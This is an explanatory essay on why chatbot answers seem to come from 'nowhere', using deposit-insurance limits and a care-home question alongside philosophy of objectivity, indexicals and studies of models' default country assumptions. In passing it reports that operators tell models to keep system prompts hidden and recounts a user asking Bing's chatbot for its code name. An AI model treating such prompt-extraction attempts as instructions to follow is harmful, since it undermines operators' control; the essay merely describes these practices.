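# Situated meaning and the view from nowhere in AI interfaces

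## How a chatbot's answer is made and why it seems to come from nobody

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers questions in ordinary prose, and AI search tools now put the same kind of answer above a list of links or in place of one. Both use a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The answers mostly arrive in one impersonal voice, with no author, place or declared values. Critics of AI call this voice the "view from nowhere", a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel used for a description of the world that depends on no particular observer's position. Situated meaning is the contrasting idea that a sentence's full meaning depends on who is speaking, to whom, where, when and why.

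Suppose someone reads about a bank in trouble and asks a chatbot, "How much of my savings is protected if my bank fails?" The chatbot replies "$250,000" and adds a sentence or two about insured deposits. That is correct for the United States, where the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits. The FDIC's brochure *Your Insured Deposits* (2024) gives the limit as $250,000 per depositor, per insured bank, for each category of account ownership. The limit was the same in September 2026, when Wack (2026), in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, reported on banks that want to sell cover above it.

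But the user never mentioned the United States. In the United Kingdom, the limit is £120,000 per person per authorised firm, according to *Deposit protection limit increase*, a notice from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays British savers when a bank collapses. Every European Union member state guarantees €100,000 or the equivalent in local currency, according to the European Banking Authority's *Deposit Guarantee Schemes data*. A saver in Madrid with €150,000 in one account who reads "$250,000" will probably conclude that all of it is safe, though €50,000 is not guaranteed.

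The right answer also depends on the date and the kind of account. The British limit was £85,000 until the end of November 2025, and the Bank of England's *PRA confirms FSCS deposit limit to be increased to £120,000* (2025) came out only thirteen days before the new limit took effect. A model whose training texts stop before then will have the old number. In the United States, a couple with a joint account can have up to $500,000 of cover at one bank. *Financial Claims Scheme*, a page from the Australian banking regulator APRA, also gives the limit as "$250,000", but in Australian dollars. A saver in Sydney who thought the American answer was about Australia would have the right figure only by coincidence.

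The bare "$250,000" is an illustration, and chatbots often do better. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put real users' questions to three commercial models and found that about 9% of the answers defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms when the question gave no hint of a country. Many of the questions, such as one about foods high in protein, have answers that depend little on the country, so the rate may well be higher for questions like the savings one.

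Suppose a user asks a different sort of question, "Is it wrong to put a parent in a care home?", and the chatbot replies that it is not wrong in itself, and that the answer depends on the parent's safety and wishes and how much the family can manage. Many people would find that sensible, and its opening clause settles what the user asked. Someone who believes children owe their parents care at home, even if it means great sacrifice, would reject that clause and would not accept "how much the family can manage" as the right test. Specifying a country would not solve this, because two sisters on the same street can disagree about their mother even when they agree on every fact about her health and the local homes. The reply leaves out a set of values: how much weight a duty to parents has against the parent's own wishes, or against a daughter's job and marriage.

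People ask chatbots both sorts of question. Ceron and colleagues used a classifier to sort the information-seeking questions in four collections of English-language prompts, and put 10.1% of them under moral values and religion and 7.4% under economics and finance. One user asked whether a courthouse wedding before the ceremony makes the ceremony less special. The researchers also separate "factoid" questions, which a single verifiable source can answer, from "analytical" ones, which need interpretation or judgement. The question about care homes is plainly analytical. The researchers' example of a factoid, the capital of France, specifies the country, but the savings question is a factoid only after somebody has picked one.

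### From collected texts to a reply

The chatbot's answer comes from a series of earlier choices by different people. No one at the company that runs it decided that this user banks in America or that family capacity outranks filial duty, and most of the people who made the earlier choices had neither question in mind. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) goes through these choices layer by layer, from the world's writing to the live conversation.

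A chatbot's answer starts with text that developers collect from enormous numbers of web pages, books and other material. Their data teams, and the organisations whose ready-made collections they use, choose which sites and languages to include, how often to refresh them and what to filter out. The people who wrote the pages have little say beyond opting out or suing over copyright. Filters can also remove more than their makers intended. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite C4, a collection of web text whose makers tried to remove harmful material but also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. A collection can also be openly tied to a particular community, as when Te Hiku Media builds Māori language models from texts that the Māori community governs.

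Before its first training, the model is a large set of numbers that encode nothing about language. The training program repeatedly gives it a stretch of text, has it predict the next piece, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct piece more likely. The developer's engineers choose this objective, how to split text into pieces, and how much of each kind of text to include. The trained model strongly tends to produce what people commonly write. If American pages about deposit insurance far outnumber British and Spanish ones in the collection, "$250,000" becomes the most likely way to finish a sentence about insured deposits, even without any assumption about where the user lives.

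A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions; it may follow a question with more questions. A further round of training, called fine-tuning, turns it into something that replies. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have people compare pairs of replies, and adjust the model towards the kind these raters prefer. The developer decides what the raters should look for, and the raters decide which reply in each pair is better. The raters are particular people; Murray-Rust and colleagues mention Kenyans paid a dollar an hour. If raters reward gentle, reassuring replies about care homes, the model will learn to give them, but a different group might have rewarded sterner ones.

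Developers increasingly write down how they want their models to behave. Company staff choose the principles, sometimes after consulting the public, and training then pushes the model towards them. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a "constitution", and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the model follows that document together with instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. OpenAI says it chose this approach because training a model to pick which instructions to obey, based on the company's own view of what is good for society, would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That worry is fair, but the model still has to reply to the care-home question somehow, and deciding whether it gives a verdict, lists considerations or asks the user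 about their mother also involves values. The written principles are an imperfect guide to what a model does, since models commonly depart from them, as Murray-Rust and colleagues note.

The chatbot's operator then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that users rarely see. The operator may be the developer or another firm, such as a bank, that has built a product on the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's own apps use one at the start of every conversation, and it encourages Claude to discuss topics "factually and objectively". So the company asks for the impersonal voice, at least in part. Anthropic is more open about its prompts than most. For each current model it publishes the version used in some chats with web search turned off, but it doesn't publish the prompts used for answers that draw on search. A published prompt also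 lists Anthropic's products for Claude to mention if the user asks. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that on most platforms the operator tells the model to keep the prompt hidden.

Many chatbots now look things up before they reply, and the product team and its search partners determine which documents the model works from. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries, sends them to search providers, and may send more specific ones after reviewing the first results. It can estimate the user's country, state or city from their internet address, and may do so by default. It can also draw on ChatGPT's memory if the user has switched that on. In OpenAI's example, a question about good restaurants "near me" becomes a search for the top restaurants in San Francisco.

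This could fix the savings answer. A user in Leeds might get "£120,000" without having typed "Britain". The assumption about place is then probably right, but it would be wrong for a Spaniard on holiday in Leeds whose money is in Madrid. When ChatGPT has used a device's precise location, OpenAI shows location details below the answer, but its help page describes no such label for the rougher estimate. By contrast, Duck.ai, the search company DuckDuckGo's chatbot service, passes the user's approximate city to the model only if the user has turned that setting on. Whether a chatbot receives the user's location therefore depends on a default that somebody chose, and even precise location data would not show what the user thinks children owe their parents.

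The last two influences are the interface and the conversation. Designers at the company decide whether the screen shows one reply or several, where the links go, and whether it shows which country the answer assumes. The user decides how to word the question and how much to reveal. The model also works from earlier turns, so a passing remark about rent in pounds can change the answer about savings ten minutes later.

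Many people contribute to a chatbot's reply: web authors, data engineers, raters, policy staff, designers and the user. Usually the user is the only one of them who sees it, which is a large part of why it seems to come from nobody.

### One reply and no byline

A chatbot's answer usually appears as a single block of prose. It consists of general statements ("deposits are protected up to...", "it is not wrong in itself to...") with no writer's name, date or place. The word "I" may appear, but it doesn't refer to a human being. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe the effect as a "single confident speaker".

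The source of the savings figure looks very different from a chatbot's answer. The FDIC brochure has the agency's name and the date of its last update on the front. It states which country's banks it covers and warns that rule changes may leave parts of it out of date. The Australian regulator's page uses a bare dollar sign, but the meaning is clear because everything around it is Australian. When someone copies the figure from either document into a chat window, this context is lost.

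A signed newspaper column is the clearest contrast to a chatbot's answer. A column on care homes has the columnist's name, a date, a newspaper with a known character, and often a story about the columnist's own father. These details don't make the argument better, but they let a reader who disagrees see whose view it is and allow for that person's perspective.

Encyclopedia entries are a harder comparison because they used an impersonal voice long before chatbots did. Anyone who objects to that voice in a chatbot has to explain why it was acceptable in an encyclopedia. Part of the explanation is that an entry has a title and a scope, so an article on deposit insurance will normally go country by country. An entry also has a publisher and an edition or, on Wikipedia, a public record of every change and footnotes to check. Everyone who opens it sees the same text, so a Spanish reader can notice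 the American assumption and get it corrected for the next person. A chatbot writes its reply for one user on one occasion, so the mistake about Madrid stays in that user's chat history.

Search engines used to respond to such questions with a list of results. Someone who typed in the savings question might have seen an American agency, a British compensation scheme and a newspaper's money pages, each under its own name, and would have had to notice that their figures differed. The ranking of a list also hides choices, but a list shows that there is more than one source, which a single reply doesn't. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) base much of their criticism on this difference. They argue that chatbots present a selection of what there is to know "as if they were objective responses", so that users cannot tell which framings and counterarguments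 were left out. Chatbots also tend to offer a choice of next steps rather than signal that a reply is open to dispute. Asking a second chatbot may not help much. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues asked models of different families and sizes for a metaphor for time, and every model gave one of the same two answers.

Chatbot answers have no byline, but those that draw on a web search often come with links. ChatGPT puts them in the text or behind a button marked "Sources". For the savings question a link can be enough, because anyone who sees that the figure comes from an American government agency can work out the rest. Links help less with the care-home question, where they show who wrote each page but not how the chatbot weighed the pages against one another. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that references can even make matters worse by giving the impression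 that someone has already done the checking. Only experiments on trust can settle whether people react this way.

Arguably, this form of answer hides little. Many users know that ChatGPT is an American product and may work out for themselves which country an answer assumes, and nobody feels deceived by an unsigned train timetable. The claim that the form hides the perspective behind a reply, meaning its assumptions, values and context, therefore needs an argument and some evidence. If it does hide that perspective, it is unclear whether a line such as "assuming you bank in the United States" would be enough to show it, or what the equivalent line would be for a question about somebody's mother.

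## The view from nowhere, objectivity and neutrality

Critics who say that chatbots speak from nowhere use Nagel's phrase as an accusation, but Nagel himself largely admired the detachment it describes. In *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), a series of Oxford lectures, he called the capacity for detachment one of our "most important and creative characteristics". In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he asked how people can reconcile that detached view with the one they have as somebody in particular. He disagrees with those who expect detachment to give them a complete understanding of the world.

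### Stepping back, and what it leaves out

For Nagel, a person becomes detached in steps. Suppose a woman comes in from the snow, puts her hand in the bath and finds the water hot. Her brother, just out of a sauna, finds the same water cool. If she steps back, she can form a new picture that includes her hand and how its temperature affects the way the water feels. Her first view is now an appearance, which the new picture explains and can correct. She can step back again, to an account of heat that doesn't mention human skin. Each picture depends less than the last on who she is and where she stands, so objectivity comes in degrees.

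This has worked best in physics, where Nagel finds three steps. First, people realise that their perceptions come from things acting on their bodies. Second, they notice that the same properties act on other objects too, and exist when nobody perceives them, so the properties need not resemble the way they look or feel. Third, they try to describe those properties without reference to how they appear to any perceiver, human or not. The description leaves out colours, smells and tastes, and keeps a structure that a creature with quite different senses could understand, as long as it could reason and do mathematics. Such a description is desirable partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* points out, it could explain both why a tree is as tall as it is and why the tree looks different from different places.

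The method begins with how things appear and ends with a description that contains no appearances. The warmth a bather feels is real, but the description leaves it out. Nagel thinks many philosophers reacted badly to this gap by insisting that whatever physics cannot describe must be either physical after all or unreal. He prefers a wider idea of objectivity, in which people think of their own point of view as one among many without treating points of view as physical objects. He expects even this objectivity to be "essentially incomplete", however intelligent the inquirer. Some things are better understood from a less detached point of view, and someone who keeps trying to be more detached gets a false picture of them that only looks objective.

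In "A Passion for the Beyond", his review of the book in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Bernard Williams noted that objectivity in Nagel's sense is a style of understanding, not a way in which some things exist. On the savings question, an American who knows that her deposits are safe up to $250,000 understands this more objectively once she sees that it is the rule where she banks, and that other countries have other rules. Her more objective description includes the place, which she used to take for granted. By Nagel's standard, then, the bare reply "$250,000" is a poor attempt at a view from nowhere, because it gives the United States limit without naming the country.

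The care-home question is harder. Nagel defends the objectivity of ethics in the same lectures, so he would say that the two disagreeing sisters can be right or wrong. But a detached view tends to leave out what it is like for their mother to leave her house after forty years, and a verdict that ignored this would be worse.

### The god trick

Two years after Nagel's book, the feminist theorist and historian of science Donna Haraway was much more hostile to the same aspiration, which she called "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere" in *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988). Many of her examples are pictures. A volume for the National Geographic Society's hundredth anniversary presented colour-enhanced images of the outer planets, which technicians had put together from digital signals, as if readers were seeing the planets directly. A dog's eye, which has very few cells for colour,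 or an insect's compound eye would give a different picture. Haraway argues that every eye and every instrument is a particular way of seeing, which picks up some things and misses others, and that the god trick is to present the result as if no particular eye or instrument had produced it.

Haraway was just as impatient with the opposite view, that scientific facts are only moves in a struggle for power, though she had found it tempting herself. She wrote that it had left feminists with "one more excuse for not learning any post-Newtonian physics". She wanted faithful accounts of a real world, along with an admission that every account comes from a particular position. She argued that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". People need to know what position a claim was made from to hold its maker accountable. They can then ask what the maker could not see from there, and whether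 someone in a different position sees the same thing.

The step from "accountable" to "more objective" is the weak point here. A columnist can sign her work and still be wrong, and an anonymous tide table can be accurate. Knowing where a claim comes from gives people a better chance of finding mistakes, which is valuable, but it doesn't mean there are fewer of them. Kukla (2008) connects the two ideas by defining objectivity as "epistemic accountability to the real". By that definition, the columnist has to answer to the facts as well as to her readers, and she can do so without pretending to have no position.

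### Examining the inquirer

The philosopher Sandra Harding argued in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) that scientists' usual methods catch only some of their mistakes, which suggests that they may need to declare their positions as well. When several laboratories repeat an experiment, one researcher's preferences tend to stand out against results that stay the same. But repetition cannot expose a belief that all the researchers share, because they bring it to every experiment. Harding adds that the rules of method start too late, because they cover how scientists test a hypothesis but hardly address how they came to choose the problem or the concepts.

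In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, for example, Elizabeth Anderson describes how scientists presented the transition from ape to human as a heroic drama in which hunting, presumably by men, drove the change. Accounts built around gathering and child care, or around language, fitted the data equally well. Many scientists in the field found the hunting story natural, and they had no routine procedure for noticing that it was a choice.

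Harding's remedy is "strong objectivity", which asks researchers to examine themselves, their community and its unquestioned beliefs as critically as they examine their subject, so that the knower is on the "same critical, causal plane" as the thing known. This is close to Nagel's advice to place ourselves in the world we are trying to understand. But Nagel writes as if a thoughtful person could do it alone, while Harding thinks a community will not see its own shared assumptions unless it starts from the lives of people it has pushed to the margins. In her theory, a standpoint is a perspective that people work out by reflecting critically on a marginal position, so nobody has one automatically.

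The chatbot's reply about care homes, which said that the answer depends partly on how much the family can manage, illustrates Harding's point. Harding draws on the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who observed that society assigns women the care of bodies, including those of the old and the sick, and that men who are free of this work easily stop seeing it as work. Someone who started from a daughter's daily life would ask who in the family will do the lifting and washing, and what she will have to give up. Asking this shows that "the family" may mean one person, though it doesn't settle whether the care home is wrong. If everyone who rated the model's replies during fine-tuning found the phrase "the family" natural, more ratings from the same sort of people would not have revealed this.

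### Four words that people run together

Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, borrowed Nagel's phrase to criticize a habit of American political reporters, which he explained in a 2010 post on his blog, PressThink. The reporter stands between two parties, sides with neither, and offers that position as a reason to trust him. Rosen objects to reporters treating their lack of a visible view as a source of authority, not to checking facts or seeing past one's own opinions. Suppose one party says a bill will cost ten billion dollars and the other says it will save money. A reporter who only quotes both protects himself from charges of bias but leaves his readers no better informed about the bill. Rosen would rather he worked out the cost and told readers his own perspective.

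Rosen is mainly complaining about neutrality, and Nagel was writing about objectivity. A claim is objective to the extent that it doesn't depend on who makes it or on how things look from where they stand. It is universal if it holds everywhere and for everyone, with no conditions left unsaid. A statement is neutral if it favours no side in a dispute. Impartiality belongs to the person judging, who applies the same standards to every side, whoever ends up winning. (Usage varies. The philosopher Hugh Lacey, whom both Stanford entries cite, calls scientific theories neutral if they make no value judgements.)

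"Water boils at 100°C" is objective but not universal. In La Paz, about 3,600 metres up, water boils at roughly 88°C because the air pressure is lower. The sentence would hold everywhere if it included the pressure. People who live near sea level rarely mention it, for the same reason that Americans rarely say which country's deposit insurance they mean. Adding the country and the date to the savings figure would likewise make it hold everywhere.

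Even a temperature reading rests on assumptions and choices, so it isn't quite a view from nowhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on objectivity explains that early thermometer makers could not check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, because they would have needed a reliable thermometer to do so. Thermometers filled with mercury, air and water disagreed between the freezing and boiling points. Air was chosen because air thermometers agreed best with one another, a test that presupposes that a thing has only one temperature at a time. Still, the reading does not depend on who happens to be looking at the thermometer. A Mexican may find 21°C cold and someone from Durham in the north of England may find it hot, but both will accept that it is 21°C.

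"The Earth is round" is objective and universal, but it cannot be neutral between people who think the Earth is flat and people who don't. An impartial judge who held both sides to the same standards of evidence would side entirely with one of them. "People have different views about the shape of the Earth" is neutral and true, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know the shape. A compromise between the two views wouldn't help either, because a position isn't better supported by evidence just because it lies between two others.

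The statement "This vaccine is safe" combines a factual claim with a value judgement. Suppose a vaccine causes a serious reaction in one person in 500,000. Researchers can measure that rate, and it is the same for the vaccine's manufacturer and its opponents. Calling the vaccine safe adds a judgement that the risk is small enough, and a risk worth taking in an epidemic may not be worth taking where the disease has died out.

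Scientists also have to judge how sure to be before accepting a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never removes all chance of error, so anyone who accepts or rejects a claim has to weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. If regulators wrongly approve a drug, some patients die of its side effects, and if they wrongly reject it, others die of the disease it would have treated. Some philosophers answer that scientists can report the probabilities and leave the decision to somebody else. That helps, but Heather Douglas found that values also affect earlier steps, such as how cautiously researchers classified disputed tissue samples from rats exposed to dioxin. She proposes that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may never replace evidence.

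The line is hard to enforce, since a scientist can pick a statistical model because it favours the result he would prefer. It still seems about right for vaccines. A regulator can set a strict threshold because she cares about children and still be impartial between the manufacturer and its critics. The claim that a vaccine is "safe" is more than an opinion, because it would be false by almost anyone's values if one person in fifty had a serious reaction.

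People disagree about whether the care-home question has an objective answer. It is easy to give a neutral reply that offends nobody, such as "families make different choices", but it doesn't help the user. Impartiality gives more guidance. An impartial person would expect no more of a daughter than of a son, and would not hold her sister to a duty she excuses in herself. (John Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, is a famous device for reasoning impartially.) Yet two impartial people can still disagree if one of them gives more weight to what children owe their parents. Seeking a universal answer can mislead, because a flat "it is wrong" or "it is not wrong" ignores the difference between a father who asked to go and a father who begged to stay at home.

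### Relativism and other objections

Haraway and Harding both argue that everyone sees from somewhere, but they deny that this makes every view as good as any other. Haraway calls relativism the "perfect mirror twin" of the claim to see everything, since someone who declares all positions equal is also refusing to admit to having one. Harding distinguishes the undisputed fact that people hold different beliefs from the claim that those beliefs are equally true. She gives the claims that the Earth is flat and that it is round as an example of beliefs that conflict.

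The history of astronomy supports their position. Sixteenth-century astronomers could not detect stellar parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position that should occur if the Earth moves round the Sun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist epistemology, people who believed that the Earth stood still took this as evidence for their view, while people who believed that it moved concluded that the stars were very far away. They disagreed because they interpreted the observation using different assumptions. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of a nearby star. Assumptions affect how people interpret evidence, but later evidence can still show that those assumptions were wrong.

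Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher of science, raises a version of the objection that is harder to answer. If some social positions are better than others for finding things out, someone has to decide which, and that person also occupies a position. Longino instead judges objectivity by how a community argues. A community is more objective if it has public places for criticism, changes its theories in response, shares standards for judging them and treats its members as intellectual equals. This approach doesn't require anyone to rank social positions in advance, so it seems to avoid the circularity reasonably well for most factual disputes. It helps less with the care-home question, because a community could meet all four conditions and still disagree indefinitely.

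Critics from outside the field, including Susan Haack, Paul Gross and Norman Levitt, charge more bluntly that feminist epistemology confuses facts with values and would censor inconvenient truths. That would be a fair criticism of anyone who let values replace evidence. Most feminist epistemologists don't, though Harding comes closer to it when she writes that "democracy-advancing values" have systematically produced less distorted beliefs. That may be true, but it is a large historical claim that needs checking case by case. Anderson offers a useful test for such claims, which is that the people conducting an inquiry must leave open the possibility of discovering that the values guiding it rest on a mistake.

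The claim that "all knowledge is situated" seems to be about everyone, everywhere, which is the sort of claim its proponents warn against. If it is an exception to its own rule, it is false, and if it isn't, it can look like no more than the opinion of some academics in the 1980s. Harding accepts that her theory is a product of its time and expects more useful theories to replace it. That is honest, but a better reply is that a claim can be both situated and universal, because where it comes from and how widely it holds are separate matters. For example, "everyone speaks with an accent" is true of everybody, including whoever says it.

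If a situated claim can hold for everyone, then showing that a claim is situated does not refute it. A critic of chatbots therefore has to show what difference a reply's hidden position made, as one can with the saver in Madrid who reads "$250,000". Pointing out that the reply came from American web pages and a particular group of raters isn't enough, because the model's reply about the boiling point of water came from them too and may be none the worse for it.

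People also object that being poor, female or foreign doesn't make anyone right, and standpoint theorists mostly agree. Harding says that starting from marginalised lives is necessary for the greatest objectivity but not sufficient (though even "necessary" seems too strong for facts such as boiling points). She points out that Hegel was not a slave, though he thought the relation of master and slave was best understood from the slave's side. Haraway warns that the standpoints of the subjugated are not "innocent", and that seeing from below takes skill.

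According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist epistemology, the field has reached a consensus that no standpoint is automatically privileged. The remaining claim is that particular people know more about particular problems, much as mechanics know more than drivers about what is wrong with a car. A housekeeper who has to understand her employers to keep her job, for example, may know things about their household that they don't. Claims like this are modest enough to test, and some will turn out false.

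## How the meaning of an answer depends on speaker, hearer and place

A saver in Madrid and a saver in Boston can both type "How much of my savings is protected if my bank fails?" and be asking different questions. The philosopher David Kaplan explained how this happens in *Demonstratives*, which he wrote in 1977 and published in 1989. He was writing about words such as "I", "here" and "now", which philosophers call indexicals because what they refer to changes from one occasion to the next.

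### A fixed rule and a changing context

Each indexical follows a fixed rule. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, "here" to the place where they are and "now" to the time. Kaplan called this rule the word's character, and the characters of all the words in a sentence combine into a character for the sentence. A context supplies a speaker, a time and a place, which turn the character into a content, the statement made on that occasion. If Tom says "I live here" in Leeds and Maria says it in Madrid, they make different statements, although the sentence has the same character. Each statement is then true or false depending on where its speaker lives.

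Kaplan separated these steps because a sentence can behave differently at each of them. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it. But when Maria says it in Madrid at noon on Friday, she is saying that she is in Madrid at that time, which could easily have been false, since she nearly took the morning train to Seville.

The rule for "my" works the same way in a question. Suppose Maria asks the savings question in Madrid, Tom asks it in Leeds and Ruth asks it in Boston, all in December 2026, and each has a single account at a local bank. Their questions share a character, which gives them the same form, about the speaker's savings and the speaker's bank. The speaker is different in each context, and the true answers are €100,000 for Maria, £120,000 for Tom and $250,000 for Ruth. These answers don't contradict one another, because they answer different questions. If Maria asks again from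 a hotel in Leeds, her answer is still €100,000, since "my bank" still means the one in Madrid.

So Maria asked a specific question about a particular bank, and a clerk there could answer it immediately. The chatbot gets only her words, without the context that completes their meaning.

The reply "$250,000" has a different gap, because it contains no "my" or "here" that a rule could apply to. The philosopher John Perry described this sort of gap in *Thought without Representation* (1986). One rainy Saturday morning in Palo Alto, his son looked out of the window and said "It is raining", and Perry, who had planned to play tennis, went back to sleep. The statement was true because it was raining in Palo Alto, though no word in it refers to Palo Alto. Perry called the place an "unarticulated constituent", a part of what someone says that no part of the sentence stands for.

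Perry also imagined a people, the Z-landers, who never travel and never hear from anywhere else. They have no name for Z-land and don't need one, because they only ever discuss rain that falls there. American web pages about deposit insurance are a little like Z-landers' talk about the weather. Their writers address people who bank in the United States, so "deposits are insured up to $250,000" is complete for those readers. A model trained on thousands of such pages learns the sentence and then produces it for readers everywhere.

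Philosophers still disagree about how the missing place gets into the meaning of the sentence. Jason Stanley argued in 2000 that the grammar contains a hidden slot for it, because in "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains" the place of the rain seems to change with John's location. The dispute makes little difference to Maria, since somebody has to supply the place whether or not the grammar has a slot for it.

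Writing and recording add a problem about time. By Kaplan's rules, "I am not here now" is false whenever anyone says it, but it worked well as a message on an answering machine. In 1998 Stefano Predelli proposed applying the rules to the context the speaker intended, in this case the time of the call. A British web page from 2024 that gave the limit as "currently £85,000" was correct for the readers its author expected. If a chatbot repeats the sentence in December 2026, "currently" refers to the new date and the sentence is false.

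### What people leave out when they talk

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel argued in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) that the meaning of all ordinary talk depends on speaker, hearer and place. He asked students to write down a conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood by it. In one conversation a husband told his wife that Dana had put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. She understood that he was talking about their four-year-old son, that it had happened on the way home from nursery school, and that until that day Dana had been too short to reach the meter. Garfinkel kept asking the students for fuller and more exact explanations. They eventually gave up and told him the task was impossible, because whatever they wrote left something else to explain.

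Listeners readily fill these gaps, but they sometimes supply a meaning the speaker didn't intend. In another of Garfinkel's experiments, ten students asked a man in the next room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. They thought he was a trainee counsellor, but he was reading out "yes" or "no" from a list that Garfinkel had drawn up at random. The students mostly heard sensible advice, and when two answers conflicted, they worked out what he must have meant. The saver in Sydney who took American dollars for Australian ones was filling a gap in the same way.

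The anthropologist Lucy Suchman applied these ideas to machines in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system for the first time. The system could detect a few events, such as a button press or the closing of a cover, and used them to select the next instruction in a plan its designers had written. It had no access to the users' conversation, in which they told each other that they were lost. If they pressed the expected button for an unexpected reason, the system gave instructions for a job they weren't doing. The users then tried to interpret those instructions as a response to what they had just done.

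A modern chatbot has much more information to work with than Suchman's photocopier. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) uses as evidence a long 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney. When Roose asked for its internal code name, the chatbot refused, apologised and gave a reason, as a polite English speaker would. When he accused it of "love-bombing", it answered with "love-learning", a new phrase built on his. Jones and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a good deal about how conversation works, at least in American English. They also point out that the way people talk reveals who they are and how they see the other person, so designers must decide how far a chatbot should respond to such clues. One famous conversation can't show how reliable this skill is. Everything the chatbot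 used was also in the transcript, unlike Maria's bank, which her question doesn't identify.

The care-home question also depends on a good deal of unstated context, though less of it is about place. A woman who signed the admission papers that morning may ask "Is it wrong to put a parent in a care home?" because she wants to know whether she can live with what she has done. A student who asks it while preparing for a debate wants arguments. The same reply could be kind to one of them and useless to the other, so the purpose of the question matters as well as the speaker.

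Treating "wrong" as an indexical that means something like "wrong by the speaker's values" would make moral disagreement disappear. Maria's €100,000 and Ruth's $250,000 are both correct, so the two women have no reason to argue. But the two sisters do disagree about their mother, and telling each of them that she is right by her own values wouldn't end the argument. A missing place is therefore an easier problem than a moral disagreement, and researchers can also measure it.

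### Which country a chatbot assumes

When a user doesn't name a country, the model often assumes one. The place, time, institutions or culture that a model assumes in this way is its default context. During the 2026 tax season, for example, accountants in Canada corrected AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadian clients. Wang and Suresh (2026) cite a trade report of this case in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, a study of what models do when only the language of the question hints at a country.

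Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on law and public services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every mention of a country, agency or statute. They gave each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They ran each version with no system prompt, with one that asked for a direct and concise answer, and with one that demanded a single answer. For each of the 2,520 replies, a bilingual annotator who couldn't see which model had written it recorded which country's rules it mainly relied on.

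With no system prompt, the American models used American rules in 29% of their replies to English prompts. Most of their other replies compared several countries or stayed general, which is a reasonable way to handle a question that names no country. When prompted in Chinese, the same models used Chinese rules 43% of the time, and the Chinese models did so 62% of the time. Asking for a concise answer made little difference to how often the models settled on one country, but demanding a single answer made a large difference. Across all seven models, 74.5% of the replies to English prompts then used American rules, and 53.3% of the replies to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules.

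The developer's nationality mattered less than one might expect. Under the single-answer instruction, the Chinese models used American rules for English prompts more often than the American models did (81% against 70%). Wang and Suresh suspect that English terms such as "income tax" mostly appear beside American institutions in the training text, but they say their design can't separate this from fine-tuning or the companies' hidden settings. The prompts are also noun phrases, which give much less detail than most real questions.

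Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested more languages and used questions with short factual answers. They translated 44 questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" and "When does the tax year end?", into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country. Then they put the questions to 32 models. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies. Other countries share some American answers, but that coincidence would account for only 26% of replies. The gap between the two figures was close to zero for Falcon 3 and 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

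These numbers make the problem look worse than it is. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. For example, it answered a question in Korean about an international dialling code with the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues call this "intrusion", but it seems a fair response to a question that didn't name a country. The harmful cases are rarer. In 6.5% of replies, the American answer replaced the local one, so someone who asked in French when "the constitution" was signed was told that it was signed in Philadelphia in 1787. In another 8.7%, the model picked an American answer that was right for some speakers of the language and wrong for others, such as 911, which is the emergency number in Mexico but not in Spain, where it is 112.

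This also helps explain why Wang and Suresh found American rules in only about 1% of replies to Chinese prompts. They recorded the main country in each reply, whereas Mor-Lan and colleagues counted every appearance of the American answer, even when it was in a list or happened to be right.

The study also found that where several countries share a language, the models favoured the more populous ones. They answered Spanish questions for Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than an even spread would give, and for Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua less often. Their answers to English questions underrepresented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. A Bolivian could therefore get the wrong answer even from a model with no bias toward the United States.

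Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made the American answer more common and the favouritism between countries weaker. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen models before and after this training, and found that the trained versions gave more answers to each question. Longer lists include more small countries, but they also tend to include the United States. This is partly because a longer list is more likely to contain any given country.

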